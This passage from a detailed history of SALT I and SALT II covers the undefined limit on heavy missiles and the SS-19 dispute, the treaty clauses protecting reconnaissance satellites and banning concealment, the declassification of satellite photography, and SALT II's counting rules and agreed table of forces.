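Article II of the Interim Agreement banned converting light ICBM launchers into heavy ones. Everyone agreed that the SS-9 was heavy and that the SS-11, the most numerous Soviet ICBM, was light, but the agreement did not define the boundary between light and heavy.

The Americans had proposed defining a heavy missile as one larger than 70 cubic metres, and they estimated the SS-11's volume at 69. Smith later told senators, in testimony quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), that the Soviets saw no need for a definition because both sides knew what the words meant.

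At the summit, Brezhnev briefly seemed ready to go further than his delegation. He told Nixon he could agree that modernisation should bring "no significant increase of either silo or missile", and they discussed whether "significant" should mean 5, 10 or 15 percent. Brezhnev wanted this to be a joint commitment. If the Americans attached their own interpretation, he said, it would look like one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington. Nixon was satisfied enough to drop a separate request for a ban on mobile ICBMs, on the ground that they had now dealt with missile size.

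But two days later the draft text mentioned only silos. Gromyko's concession to Kissinger was to insert "substantially" before "increased". Kissinger protested that this weakened a sentence Washington had just approved. He asked for a limit of 10 to 15 percent, and Smirnov asked what the parties would do about an increase of 15½ percent. To show American flexibility, Kissinger also pointed out that his side had not insisted on limiting the missile's volume. The parties eventually agreed to no significant increase in silo dimensions, with "significant" meaning more than 10 to 15 percent.

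In a unilateral statement on 26 May, the American delegation regretted that the Soviets had not accepted a common definition of a heavy ICBM. It said the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM "having a volume significantly greater" than the largest light one then in service. Such a statement records how one party reads an agreement and does not bind a party that has refused to accept it. The delegation had made another unilateral statement on 20 May, saying that the United States would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

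### What fifteen percent allows

A limit on a silo's dimensions can still allow a proportionally larger increase in its volume. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π/4 times the square of its diameter times its depth.

A silo 4 metres across and 25 metres deep holds about 314 cubic metres. If both its width and depth increase by 15 percent, it measures 4.6 metres by 28.75 metres and holds about 478 cubic metres, an increase of 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52).

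| Increase allowed | Depth only | Diameter only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 percent | 10% more volume | 21% | 33% |
| 15 percent | 15% more volume | 32% | 52% |

The parties had not agreed which column applied. Nitze insisted in 1972 that the negotiating history allowed the full increase in one dimension, or perhaps split between two, but not the full increase in both. The agreed text does not contain that restriction.

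Even his stricter reading would have limited only the size of the silo, not the size of the missile inside it. An ICBM that fires its engines inside the silo needs space around it for the exhaust, and a designer can use some of that space for a wider missile. If compressed gas pushes the missile out before the engines light, it can fill still more of the silo. The defence analyst Colin Gray, cited in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), estimated that this could increase the usable diameter by up to half. He concluded that the agreement did not meaningfully restrain the size of light missiles.

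In 1974 the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into silos that had held the SS-11. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation that was highly critical of SALT, gave the SS-19's volume as about 100 cubic metres and the SS-11's as 69, which is an increase of 45 percent. In its 1979 paper, the foundation put the increase at more than 60 percent without showing the calculation. A 45 percent increase in volume requires an increase of only about 13 percent in each dimension, which would have been within the 10 to 15 percent that the parties had agreed to allow for silo dimensions.

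American intelligence found no silo enlarged beyond that allowance. The SS-19 was far larger than the 70 cubic metres the Americans had proposed, but Moscow had rejected that number. Article II banned only "heavy" missiles, a term without an agreed meaning. In February 1978 the executive branch told the Senate that the SS-19's size was not a violation and that Soviet negotiators had made clear in 1972 that they did not accept the American statement. By then, the draft of SALT II separated light from heavy missiles by launch-weight and throw-weight.

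The Soviets also complained. In another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, from after the agreement, Brezhnev told Kissinger that the United States had found a way to fit a bigger Minuteman into the same silo, "though with some violations".

### The charge of deception

David Sullivan, a CIA analyst from 1971 to 1978, argued in a 1979 article in the journal *Strategic Review* that the Soviets had deceived Nixon and Kissinger. By then he was working for Senator Lloyd Bentsen. Middleton reported in the *New York Times* (*Deception Alleged in First Arms Talks*, 1979) that the article drew on a highly classified study Sullivan had written at the CIA.

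Sullivan held that the Soviets were already producing the SS-19 in May 1972 and refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile to protect it. He said Moscow had won its higher submarine ceiling by arguing that its boats had no forward bases, when it had already developed the SS-N-8, a missile that could reach most American targets from home ports. He also said that Brezhnev and Nixon had promised each other not to build mobile missiles, that Brezhnev would not put the promise in writing, and that the Soviet Union had secretly stockpiled about a hundred SS-16s.

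The submarine charge is the weakest, because American officials knew the new missile was coming. The briefing notes Kissinger's office prepared for the summit state that the Soviets were completing a submarine missile with a range of 3,000 nautical miles, and Smith's telegram on the state of the talks lists the SS-N-8, under its provisional name, among the modern missiles a limit should cover. American officials may still have given too much weight to the argument from geography.

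Sullivan has a better case on the SS-19. The Soviet Union had a larger missile on the way and so had an obvious reason to refuse a limit on missile size, which makes Brezhnev's willingness to accept one look odd. He may not have connected the wording with a particular missile programme, or he may have been misleading Nixon. The record of their conversation fits either explanation. But his negotiators withdrew the commitment before the signing. Smith had warned Kissinger days earlier that the Soviets were unlikely to define a heavy missile, and had predicted an agreed statement on silos with an American statement beside it. The American unilateral statement records the Soviet refusal. American officials therefore knew that they had no agreed limit on missile size, even if they did not know about the SS-19.

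Kissinger gave Congress a more reassuring account. On 15 June 1972, Middleton reports, he told members that a specific statement in the agreement barred either side from replacing a light missile with one larger than the heaviest existing light missile. Only the American statement came close to such a ban. At a press briefing the same day, he said that a serious challenge to numbers the United States had not specified, but on which it had made its view clear, would threaten the whole new relationship with Moscow. When the SS-19 appeared, the United States raised the matter and then conceded that the Soviet Union had broken no agreed term.

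Soviet silence about ICBM silos did no comparable damage. The losses came where a roof hid the weapon during production, or where the parties had left a category undefined. Better data would have helped with the submarines, though a Soviet list of hulls would have been hard to check from orbit. It would have helped less with the heavy-missile limit, because the Americans already had a good estimate of the SS-11's size and a number to propose, but could not get the Soviets to agree to that number.

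## The 1972 clause protecting satellites

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three short paragraphs on verification. Neither article uses the word "satellite", but both forbid each country to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide from them the weapons that the agreements limit. Both also let each country keep its existing construction practices, so Soviet yards continued to assemble submarines in covered halls after 1972.

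### What the words require

The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history that draws on declassified American files, prints Article XII in full, and *1972 SALT I* (1972) prints Article V. The two articles differ only in the name of the agreement.

Each party "shall use" the national technical means "at its disposal" to assure itself that the other side is complying. Read literally, this requires each party to monitor the other. NTI describes the parties more loosely as entitled to use such means, and both governments behaved as if this were a right. "At its disposal" leaves the choice of instrument open, so a country could replace an old satellite with a better one without asking. The text doesn't make clear whether the phrase covers a listening post in a third country, such as the American ones in Turkey and Iran.

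Each party must monitor the other "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A state controls its own airspace, so this condition rules out spy flights over the other's territory, like that of the American U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in May 1960. It permits satellites, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space open to all countries and lets none claim it. It also permits ships and aircraft that listen from outside the other country's territory. But neither article lists these principles or states that photography from orbit satisfies them.

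In the next paragraph, the non-interference clause, each party undertakes "not to interfere with" the other's national technical means, provided that they operate lawfully under the previous paragraph. Shooting down a photographic satellite, blinding its camera with a laser or jamming its radio link would all seem to count as interference, though the text gives no examples. The clause protects only means of verification, but a satellite that counts silos on one pass may photograph a tank factory on the next. Disabling its camera would stop both uses, so in practice the clause also protected a good deal of ordinary spying.

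The clause does not forbid a country to build or test weapons that could destroy satellites. The Soviet Union had tested such a weapon in October 1970, during the talks, with the satellites Cosmos 373, 374 and 375. American officials wondered after 1972 whether further development would itself amount to interference, according to The Space Review. According to a February 1978 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, President Carter had announced in 1977 that the two governments would discuss "a commitment not to destroy one another's satellites". They held those talks in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement. A general promise of that kind would also have covered communications and navigation satellites, which the 1972 clause did not clearly protect.

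The third paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" of compliance with the agreement. Concealment therefore breaks the rule only if it is deliberate, impedes satellites or other technical means, and hides something relevant to the agreement's limits. A camouflage net over a new ICBM silo meets all three conditions, but the same net over a tank park does not, because SALT did not limit tanks. A shed over a silo under repair is harder to judge, because a photograph does not show why the shed is there. The text does not define "deliberate" or name anyone to rule on violations, although either party could raise a question in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the confidential body the agreements set up.

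The ban on concealment covered only what the agreements limited, so a country could lawfully hide much of what its rival most wanted to know. This was true of both 1972 agreements, according to an analysis later released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret American agency that ran the satellites. According to the analysis, restrictions on a weapon's quality are usually harder to verify than restrictions on its quantity, and the things SALT protected from concealment were "a declining share" of those that affected the strategic balance. The later dispute over coded missile-test signals arose largely over things that affected that balance but that the ban did not cover.

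The paragraph ends with an exception, which says that the duty not to conceal "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". This exception kept the submarine halls lawful. It applies only to the ban on concealment, so a country could not use its customary practices to excuse interfering with a satellite. The word "current" made the practices of 1972 the baseline, so Soviet yards could keep using the kind of roof they already had, but a new kind of cover was open to challenge. Each side needed old photographs to tell the difference. On 20 May 1972, Gerard Smith stated for the record that the United States attached importance to Article V as it applied to submarines outside the halls, whether fitting out or in their berths.

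### From protest to tolerance

Soviet officials had at first opposed photography from space. The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960, three months after the Soviet Union shot down the U-2. Soviet diplomats denounced such flights as espionage, and in June 1962 they proposed a declaration at the United Nations that would have condemned the use of satellites to gather intelligence on other countries.

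By then the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites, the first of which had flown successfully in April 1962. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, notes that the loud opposition faded once the Soviets were launching them. In 1964 Khrushchev told William Benton, a visiting former senator, that Soviet satellites had photographed American bases, and offered to show President Johnson the pictures.

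American secrecy may have made it easier for Moscow to stop protesting. Early in his presidency, Kennedy ordered the whole satellite programme kept secret. According to Richelson, he feared that the Soviet Union would try to shoot down the satellites, as it had the U-2, especially if Washington openly admitted to spying from space. Some advisers warned that a hidden programme would be easier to portray as illegitimate. Kennedy's choice meant that Soviet leaders did not have to answer a public American boast about photographing their country, and could ignore the satellites without seeming to give in.

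The 1960s treaties strengthened this tolerance without mentioning it. The 1963 test ban had no verification clause, but the United States monitored it partly with Vela satellites, built to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. The Space Review calls them in effect the first satellites used to verify a treaty. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* presents the Outer Space Treaty as a bargain in which the United States accepted a package of restrictions in return for the legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries without permission. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit, while governments came to treat arms control verification as a peaceful use of space. But the treaty does not mention reconnaissance, so a government could still have revived the old objection when it suited.

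### Putting it in writing

As SALT approached, some American officials doubted that secret satellites should play any part in it. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite that would be used only to verify a treaty. Neither country would have to disclose its existing satellites, and either could use the open satellite's pictures to challenge a violation it had first found by secret means. The administration did not take up the idea.

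The NRO worried instead that a treaty might restrict its own satellites by accident. American officials were considering a ban on MIRV tests, and one way to define such a test was by the release of several objects in space. Film-carrying satellites also released several objects. The two types then in service each dropped two film capsules, and HEXAGON, a large new satellite due to fly in 1971, would drop four. In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that his colleagues had tried and failed to write a definition that separated film capsules from warheads. He went through what the other side could observe, including the time and place of release, the weight, the propulsion, and how quickly the object slowed in the atmosphere. A country could test a warhead that resembled a capsule in any of these respects. A colleague added that if the Americans challenged any change in a satellite,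 the Soviets could challenge HEXAGON on its first launch. A treaty that described permitted satellites in detail would thus have caused trouble for the country with the more ambitious satellites, and the vague phrase "national technical means" avoided this problem.

It is unclear which delegation first drafted the non-interference clause, but the American files show that both wanted something like it well before the signing. The delegates discussed verification informally as the third round of talks ended in December 1970. The Americans recorded the Soviet position as a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". They also noted implied understandings that neither side would interfere with the other's national means, and that neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. These understandings contained most of the eventual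 clause, including its exception for established building practices.

America's allies also wanted the promise in writing. After the Soviet tests of October 1970, and after an American missile-warning satellite failed to reach its proper orbit that November, French newspapers reported that someone had tampered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of tampering, but NATO officials grew concerned that a SALT agreement might lack a specific clause against interference. The NRO then became worried that NATO was discussing its satellites at all.

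The last disagreement was over how much Moscow would endorse. American negotiators planned to read into the record a statement that the duty to act lawfully would not require changes in "current operating practices and procedures" for national technical means. The statement implied that the existing work of American satellites and listening posts was legal. The Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent, which could later have been interpreted as consent. On 2 February 1972 it changed its position. If the Americans read the statement, it would reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation.

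This divided the American government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree to the statement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted at least a formal American statement. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred no formal statement. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, wrote in March that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites, or the ground stations in third countries. The signed articles protect existing practices only in building and repairing weapons. They have no equivalent sentence about monitoring practices, so the Soviets accepted monitoring without endorsing every method the Americans used.

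### Why a closed state accepted it

American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union, and a Soviet refusal to sign would not have stopped them. Only an attack on the satellites could have done that, and it would have invited attacks on Soviet satellites and perhaps much worse. The Soviet Union did give something up by signing, because the 1970 tests suggested that it might soon be able to destroy a low-flying satellite. But it could keep and continue developing the weapon as long as it did not use it on a satellite verifying the agreements.

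The clause also protected Soviet satellites, the only Soviet motive mentioned in the American record of December 1970. Soviet officers could read the number of American missiles in an annual report, but they needed photographs to be sure it was true. They also needed to photograph other countries, above all China, whose troops had fought Soviet border guards in March 1969. The clause protected Soviet satellites only from the United States, but no other country could have threatened them in those years.

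Finally, the clause took the place of inspectors. The State Department account that Atomic Archive reprints describes the promises not to interfere or conceal as important steps to strengthen assurance against violations. For Soviet leaders, a satellite had advantages over an inspector because it could not look under a roof, talk to a worker or arrive without warning. The United States kept the satellite photographs secret, so they revealed nothing to Soviet citizens or to the Soviet diplomats whom the General Staff kept uninformed. Because the clause exempted current practices, no Soviet shipyard had to change how it worked.

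The evidence comes mostly from the American side, so how much each reason mattered in Moscow is an inference. But almost every part of the clause required the Soviet Union to refrain from doing something, and no part required it to supply a number, a name or a map.

### What the clause added to the satellites

The clause gave legal standing to the satellite reconnaissance both countries had done for a decade, but it did not improve either country's cameras. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough in their photographs to declare that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because the satellites would have found them. That confidence made it possible to negotiate limits on launchers. If the two governments had signed the same three paragraphs in 1958, before either had a reconnaissance satellite, the clause would have protected almost nothing, and neither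 government could have counted the other's silos.

The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet space scientist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. This mattered because a written commitment is harder to abandon quietly than an unwritten practice. An attack on a satellite was now a breach of an agreement as well as a hostile act, and a new roof that hid a shipyard from satellites gave the other side grounds for a formal complaint.

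The prospect of an agreement did help save one satellite program, HEXAGON. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan for SALT, then produced papers showing that the American proposals all assumed the wide-area photographs HEXAGON would supply. Nixon restored it and cancelled a manned observation station instead. When the Budget Bureau tried again that November, the intelligence agencies argued that the talks had made HEXAGON more necessary than ever. Arms control therefore influenced what the United States could see, but through a budget decision made three years before the 1972 clause.

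Good verification also required enough satellites. The NRO worked out what different treaties would require. At the time, it planned an average of four HEXAGON missions a year and four of GAMBIT, the satellite that took close-up pictures of particular sites. In the most demanding case it would need six of each, at an additional cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The extra HEXAGONs would search built-up areas twice every six months for mobile missile defences, and the extra GAMBITs would revisit naval targets every two months. In May 1972, the month of the signing, the committee that assigned targets to the satellites was making plans in case the next HEXAGON failed. The best it could do was to bring a GAMBIT launch forward from August to July.

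The people who ran the satellites were less confident than the negotiators. One NRO officer wrote that Coyle needed to "temper the optimism" of everyone involved in the talks. In August 1972 Lew Allen, by then a major general, described a violation that would be hard to catch. The Soviet Union might develop a missile defence interceptor disguised as an anti-aircraft missile, and photographs would probably not reveal it. Anti-aircraft missile tests often sent out no telemetry, so if the Soviets sent none, the ban on concealment would not help and the Americans would have "no opportunity to protest".

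Coyle thought the treaties would change little about what the United States tried to find out. That October, he wrote that American satellites would concentrate on threats "whether covered by treaty or not". The Americans needed to know about Soviet MIRVs and mobile missiles in any case.

### An open secret until 1978

The United States thus had a treaty right to use satellites whose existence it would not admit. Officials called what they refused to confirm the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, as distinct from details about it. This fact was hardly a secret, because newspapers had printed remarks about it that President Johnson made in Nashville in March 1967 and meant to be off the record. He had said that satellite photographs alone justified the cost of the space programme, because he knew from them how many missiles the enemy had.

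Secrecy about the satellites became awkward when the administration had to persuade Congress that it could detect cheating. On 8 June 1972 Defense Secretary Laird urged Kissinger to acknowledge the satellites, which he said were "widely known", to make the administration's assurances more believable. Two of Kissinger's aides advised against it, and he agreed with them. The documents that Richelson collected show that officials reconsidered the question in 1974, 1976 and 1977, and again decided against disclosure. In 1974 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, complained that officials asked about verification had to either break the security rules or seem evasive. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, replied that the country had little to gain from disclosure and much to lose.

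As SALT II approached, the case for acknowledging the satellites grew stronger, and in August 1978 Secretary of State Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the arms control agency, wrote to Carter to recommend it. The Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification of the "fact of" US Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978), a briefing for the director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, set out the arguments on each side. Disclosure would help officials defend the treaty and make the government more credible. But keeping the "fact of" classified was the "first line of defense for security", and one admission would bring demands for more. The Soviets might react badly, as might developing countries at the United Nations, and the government could not undo the disclosure. Turner had preferred to declassify quietly and "just casually start talking about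 the subject".

The briefing also mentioned a criminal case that might force the government to acknowledge its satellites. Prosecutors were about to try William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the newest American photographic satellite. In the autumn of 1978, American officials still could not tell the public that the satellite existed, even though the Soviet government already had its manual.

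Carter approved the change on 21 September and announced it on 1 October in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He called photographic satellites a stabilising influence in world affairs because they helped monitor arms control agreements. He acknowledged only photography, and the government did not admit to collecting signals by satellite until 1996.

The CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) reported none of the feared adverse responses from Congress, allies, the United Nations or the Soviet Union. The secrecy had hardly kept Moscow ignorant of the satellites, and a Soviet diplomat named Vasev observed only that some third countries might be sensitive about the announcement. The announcement also did little to help SALT II. According to the memorandum, the American public remained sceptical about verification, as the agency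 had predicted, and the government might have to release photographs to persuade people.

### After New START

Later agreements kept the clause and added to it. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, repeats the first two paragraphs. SALT II repeats all three and extends the ban on concealment to some test signals. Its text, reproduced in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, also introduces active help: the parties may take "cooperative measures" so that satellites can tell types of bomber apart by their visible features. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles combined the clause with inspections and let the United States ask the Soviets up to six times a year to slide back the roofs at bases for certain mobile ICBMs while satellites passed over. The START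 treaty of 1991 and New START, signed in 2010, also protected national technical means alongside inspections and data exchanges.

Most of these protections are no longer in force. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, START expired in 2009 and the intermediate-range treaty ended in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no option for renewal. Its non-interference clause was the last one attached to a limit on the two countries' long-range weapons.

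The Threshold Test Ban Treaty appears still to bind both governments. It entered into force in December 1990 and renews every five years unless one party gives notice. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions has a similar clause. But both treaties protect technical means only for checking compliance with their own limits on explosions. A satellite that photographs a test site has a claim to protection under them, and a lawyer could argue that this protection applies throughout its orbit, including when it photographs missile fields. An opposing lawyer would answer that counting missiles no longer verifies compliance with any treaty.

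Other obligations are more general. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war requires each country to notify the other if it detects interference with its missile-warning systems and the situation could lead to war, but it does not forbid the interference itself. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to pay due regard to each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, and the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force. These rules would apply to the destruction of a satellite. It is much less certain whether they would apply to a laser that dazzles a camera for a few minutes, and none of them forbids a country from putting a roof over a silo.

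The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before New START expired, proposes an interim arrangement to follow it. Because Russia opposes intrusive inspections, the plan would rely on satellites instead, as SALT did. It would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads, restore notifications and data exchanges, and preserve the rule against interfering with satellites. The United States and Russia could sign it as a treaty or adopt it as a political understanding, which other nuclear states might join.

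Its main addition is what the Federation of American Scientists calls "cooperative technical means". A country would open silo doors as a satellite passed, to show whether there were missiles inside. It would paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers so that analysts could tell them apart. It might also take the cover off a missile's warheads during an agreed pass. The satellite could not distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, but if it saw four objects, analysts would know the missile carried no more than four warheads at that moment. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness, would watch for unexplained traffic at weapon stores.

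Much would depend on who chose the missile and how much notice the owner received. If the owner chose, or had weeks to prepare, it could show a lightly loaded missile and leave the others closed. It could also add warheads after the satellite had passed. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that some uncertainty would remain, but argues that such an arrangement would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would make deception more expensive. It would still require far more of a secretive government than the 1972 clause did. Moscow could comply with SALT I without doing anything new, but this arrangement would require it to hand over data and display its weapons.

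The plan also relies on commercial satellites. Companies now photograph missile bases in detail and sell the pictures to many customers. It is doubtful whether the old wording would protect their satellites. A company's satellite may be "at the disposal" of a government that buys its images, but the 1972 negotiators had in mind satellites owned by the two states. A new agreement would have to state whether jamming a private satellite counts as interference.

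## The counting rules and the shared table of numbers in SALT II

A satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. This did not matter for the Interim Agreement, which did not limit MIRVs. But SALT II set separate ceilings for MIRVed missiles and for bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. The negotiators therefore needed counting rules, which assign a weapon to a category by what the other side can see of it, regardless of what it actually carries. They also agreed on a table of both countries' numbers, something the Soviet side had avoided in SALT I.

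The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limited each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 during 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Of those 1,320, no more than 1,200 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

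### When a weapon begins to count

In 1972 the two governments had quarrelled over submarines that Soviet yards were still building under a roof. SALT II avoided the problem by starting the count later. A submarine's launchers counted once the boat began sea trials, and other weapons assembled in a plant counted once they left it. Until then, neither side needed to know what was inside the building. A country could have built up a large uncounted reserve indoors, so the treaty also barred each side from having more weapons under construction than a "normal construction schedule" required, though it gave no number for what was normal.

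Once a weapon counted, it went on counting in storage or under repair until its owner dismantled it by an agreed procedure.

The negotiators also closed the gap in the 1972 limit on silos. SALT II limited the increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent, about what widening it by 15 percent would produce, and let each country divide the increase between width and depth. The treaty also defined a "heavy" missile for the first time, as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, which was the heaviest light missile in service at the signing and had been at the centre of the earlier dispute.

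### The type rule

The treaty's main rule for counting MIRVs was the type rule, which the *SALT II Text* (1979) sets out in agreed statements attached to Article II. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with one warhead. If a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, except those used for tests and training. If a single silo was found to contain or fire a MIRVed missile, the others of its type would also count as MIRVed.

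The statements list the missiles this covered. The American ones were the Minuteman III, Poseidon and Trident. The Soviet ones, listed under both their Soviet and American names, were the RS-16 (SS-17), RS-18 (SS-19), RS-20 (SS-18) and RSM-50 (SS-N-18). Diplomats had used only the American names for a decade, so including Soviet names was a change. It was a modest one, because the RS numbers were labels for use with foreigners. The Soviet military called the RS-18 the UR-100N.

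The type rule over-counted mainly Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had tested all four of its listed types both with MIRVs and with a single warhead, so an SS-19 carrying one warhead counted the same as an SS-19 carrying several. The United States deployed its listed missiles only with MIRVs. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, told senators in a closed hearing on 29 November 1977 that the Soviet Union might have fewer MIRVed missiles than the rule implied, but that the United States would count the maximum and the Soviets had agreed to this. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) reproduces the hearing with deletions.

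Moscow's reasons can only be inferred. The ceilings were high enough to absorb some over-counting, as the table of numbers would show. A single-warhead missile that already counted as MIRVed could later receive MIRVs without using up any more of the allowance. To prove that a particular missile carried one warhead, the Soviets would have had to open the silo and show it to someone, which their leaders were unwilling to do.

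Under the rule, older Soviet silos built for missiles such as the SS-9 and SS-11 did not count as MIRVed. At the same hearing, Senator Howard Baker asked what would happen if Soviet engineers designed a MIRVed missile that fitted one of them without visible changes to the silo. Warnke answered that developing a new missile produced many signs that American satellites and other technical means could detect, so the United States would learn of it even if the silo looked the same.

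Senator John Glenn had raised a harder objection with Secretary of State Vance on 3 November. A country could test a missile whose dispenser was built to hold 50 or 75 warheads but release only four or five, and observers would record only the ones released. Vance replied that nobody would risk relying on a system they had not tested. His answer is most convincing for a precise strike on missile silos, the attack that worried American officials most, because an untested load might scatter its warheads. It is weaker for an attack on cities, which would need less precision.

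Under the finished treaty, neither country could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Each could develop one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen. Warnke told the journalist Walter Pincus in a May 1979 interview that the SS-18 could have carried thirty to forty warheads but would be held to ten. He regarded this as a large Soviet concession, because the ability to lift many warheads was the main military advantage of big missiles.

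### Two silo fields in Ukraine

The type rule depended on interpreters being able to distinguish one type of launcher from another. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, silos for MIRVed SS-19s and silos for single-warhead SS-11s looked too much alike to tell apart, so the parties agreed to count every ICBM launcher in the two areas as MIRVed.

The CIA had counted 120 launchers there in October 1972, before the SS-19 entered service. If all of these still held single-warhead missiles in 1979, they took up 120 of the 820 launchers the Soviet Union was allowed for land-based MIRVed missiles, or about 15 percent. But at the signing the Soviet Union declared only 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers, including all those at the two fields, which was 212 below the ceiling. The over-count would therefore constrain the Soviet Union only if it wanted to build up to the ceiling.

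To keep the problem from recurring, the parties agreed that any launcher or submarine built or converted after the treaty took effect must have external features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Work already under way when the treaty was signed was exempt.

### Bombers that look alike

An aircraft's type is easy to see, but one airframe can do several jobs. To deal with this, SALT II first named the heavy bombers of the day: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which the Americans called the Bear and the Bison. Every aircraft of these types counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job, such as the absence of a bomb bay. Satellites had to be able to verify these differences, with the owner's help if necessary.

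The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as refueling tankers. It promised to give them observable differences, showing that they could not perform a bomber's mission, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties required no distinguishing feature on the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. They agreed that in its existing form it was a different type.

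The United States also needed an exception. It planned to put cruise missiles on some of its B-52s, and Glenn asked Vance how anyone would know which ones. A strict type rule would have counted every B-52 as a cruise-missile bomber as soon as one was equipped. The United States had 1,046 launchers of MIRVed missiles and 574 heavy bombers, so its total would have been about 1,620, against a ceiling of 1,320. The treaty therefore left heavy bombers of existing types out of the cruise-missile category if they looked different from the ones that carried the missiles, even if the difference did not affect what the plane could do. The US Air Force later added a curved fairing, visible from above, where the wing joined the body of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles.

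The rule counting stored weapons mainly affected American bombers. In November 1977 Warnke put the American total at about 2,150 launchers and bombers, depending on how many B-52s were counted. Since the United States had 1,710 missile launchers, that left about 440 bombers. A year later the agreed table listed 574. The United States had built no B-52s since 1962, so the additional 134 or so must largely have been stored planes that the earlier figure left out.

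Washington could accept counting its old aircraft for much the same reason Moscow could accept the type rule. Counting them did not push the United States over 2,400, and scrapping a few dozen would meet the lower ceiling. Vance told the senators that the proposed agreement would require no real American reductions except in mothballed forces such as those B-52s.

### The agreed numbers

On 18 June 1979, the day the treaty was signed, the heads of the two delegations signed a memorandum listing the numbers of strategic arms each country had on 1 November 1978. Each country also separately declared the numbers it had on the day of signing. The last row of the table totals the launchers and bombers, and the indented lines are already included in the figures above them.

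| Category | US, Nov. 1978 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – fixed | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| – for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| – equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
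| **Total** | **2,284** | **2,504** | **2,283** | **2,504** |

The documents also had lines for ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, all of them zero.

By these figures the Soviet Union was 104 over the initial ceiling of 2,400 and 254 over the later one of 2,250. The United States was 116 under the initial ceiling and, on the November figures, 34 over the later one. Moscow could choose what to remove. It would have had to start dismantling the first 104 on the day the treaty took effect and finish within three months for bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. It would have had to dismantle the other 150 during 1981.

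The reduction was close to what American officials had expected. In November 1977, Vance told the committee that the Soviets would have to take down about 300 systems. The negotiators had not yet chosen a final ceiling between 2,160 and 2,250, a range that meant removing between 254 and 344 systems from a force of 2,504. They settled on 2,250, which required the fewest removals. The limit looks more demanding when compared with the American estimate that the Soviet Union would have more than 3,000 systems in 1985 without an agreement. That estimate depended on guesses about Soviet plans, which satellites could not check.

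The MIRV ceilings required no reductions. The Soviet Union had 704 launchers for MIRVed missiles in November and 752 in June, well below the ceiling of 1,200. In those seven and a half months it added 32 on land and 16 at sea while its overall launcher numbers stayed the same, which suggests it was fitting new missiles to existing launchers.

### How Moscow came to sign figures

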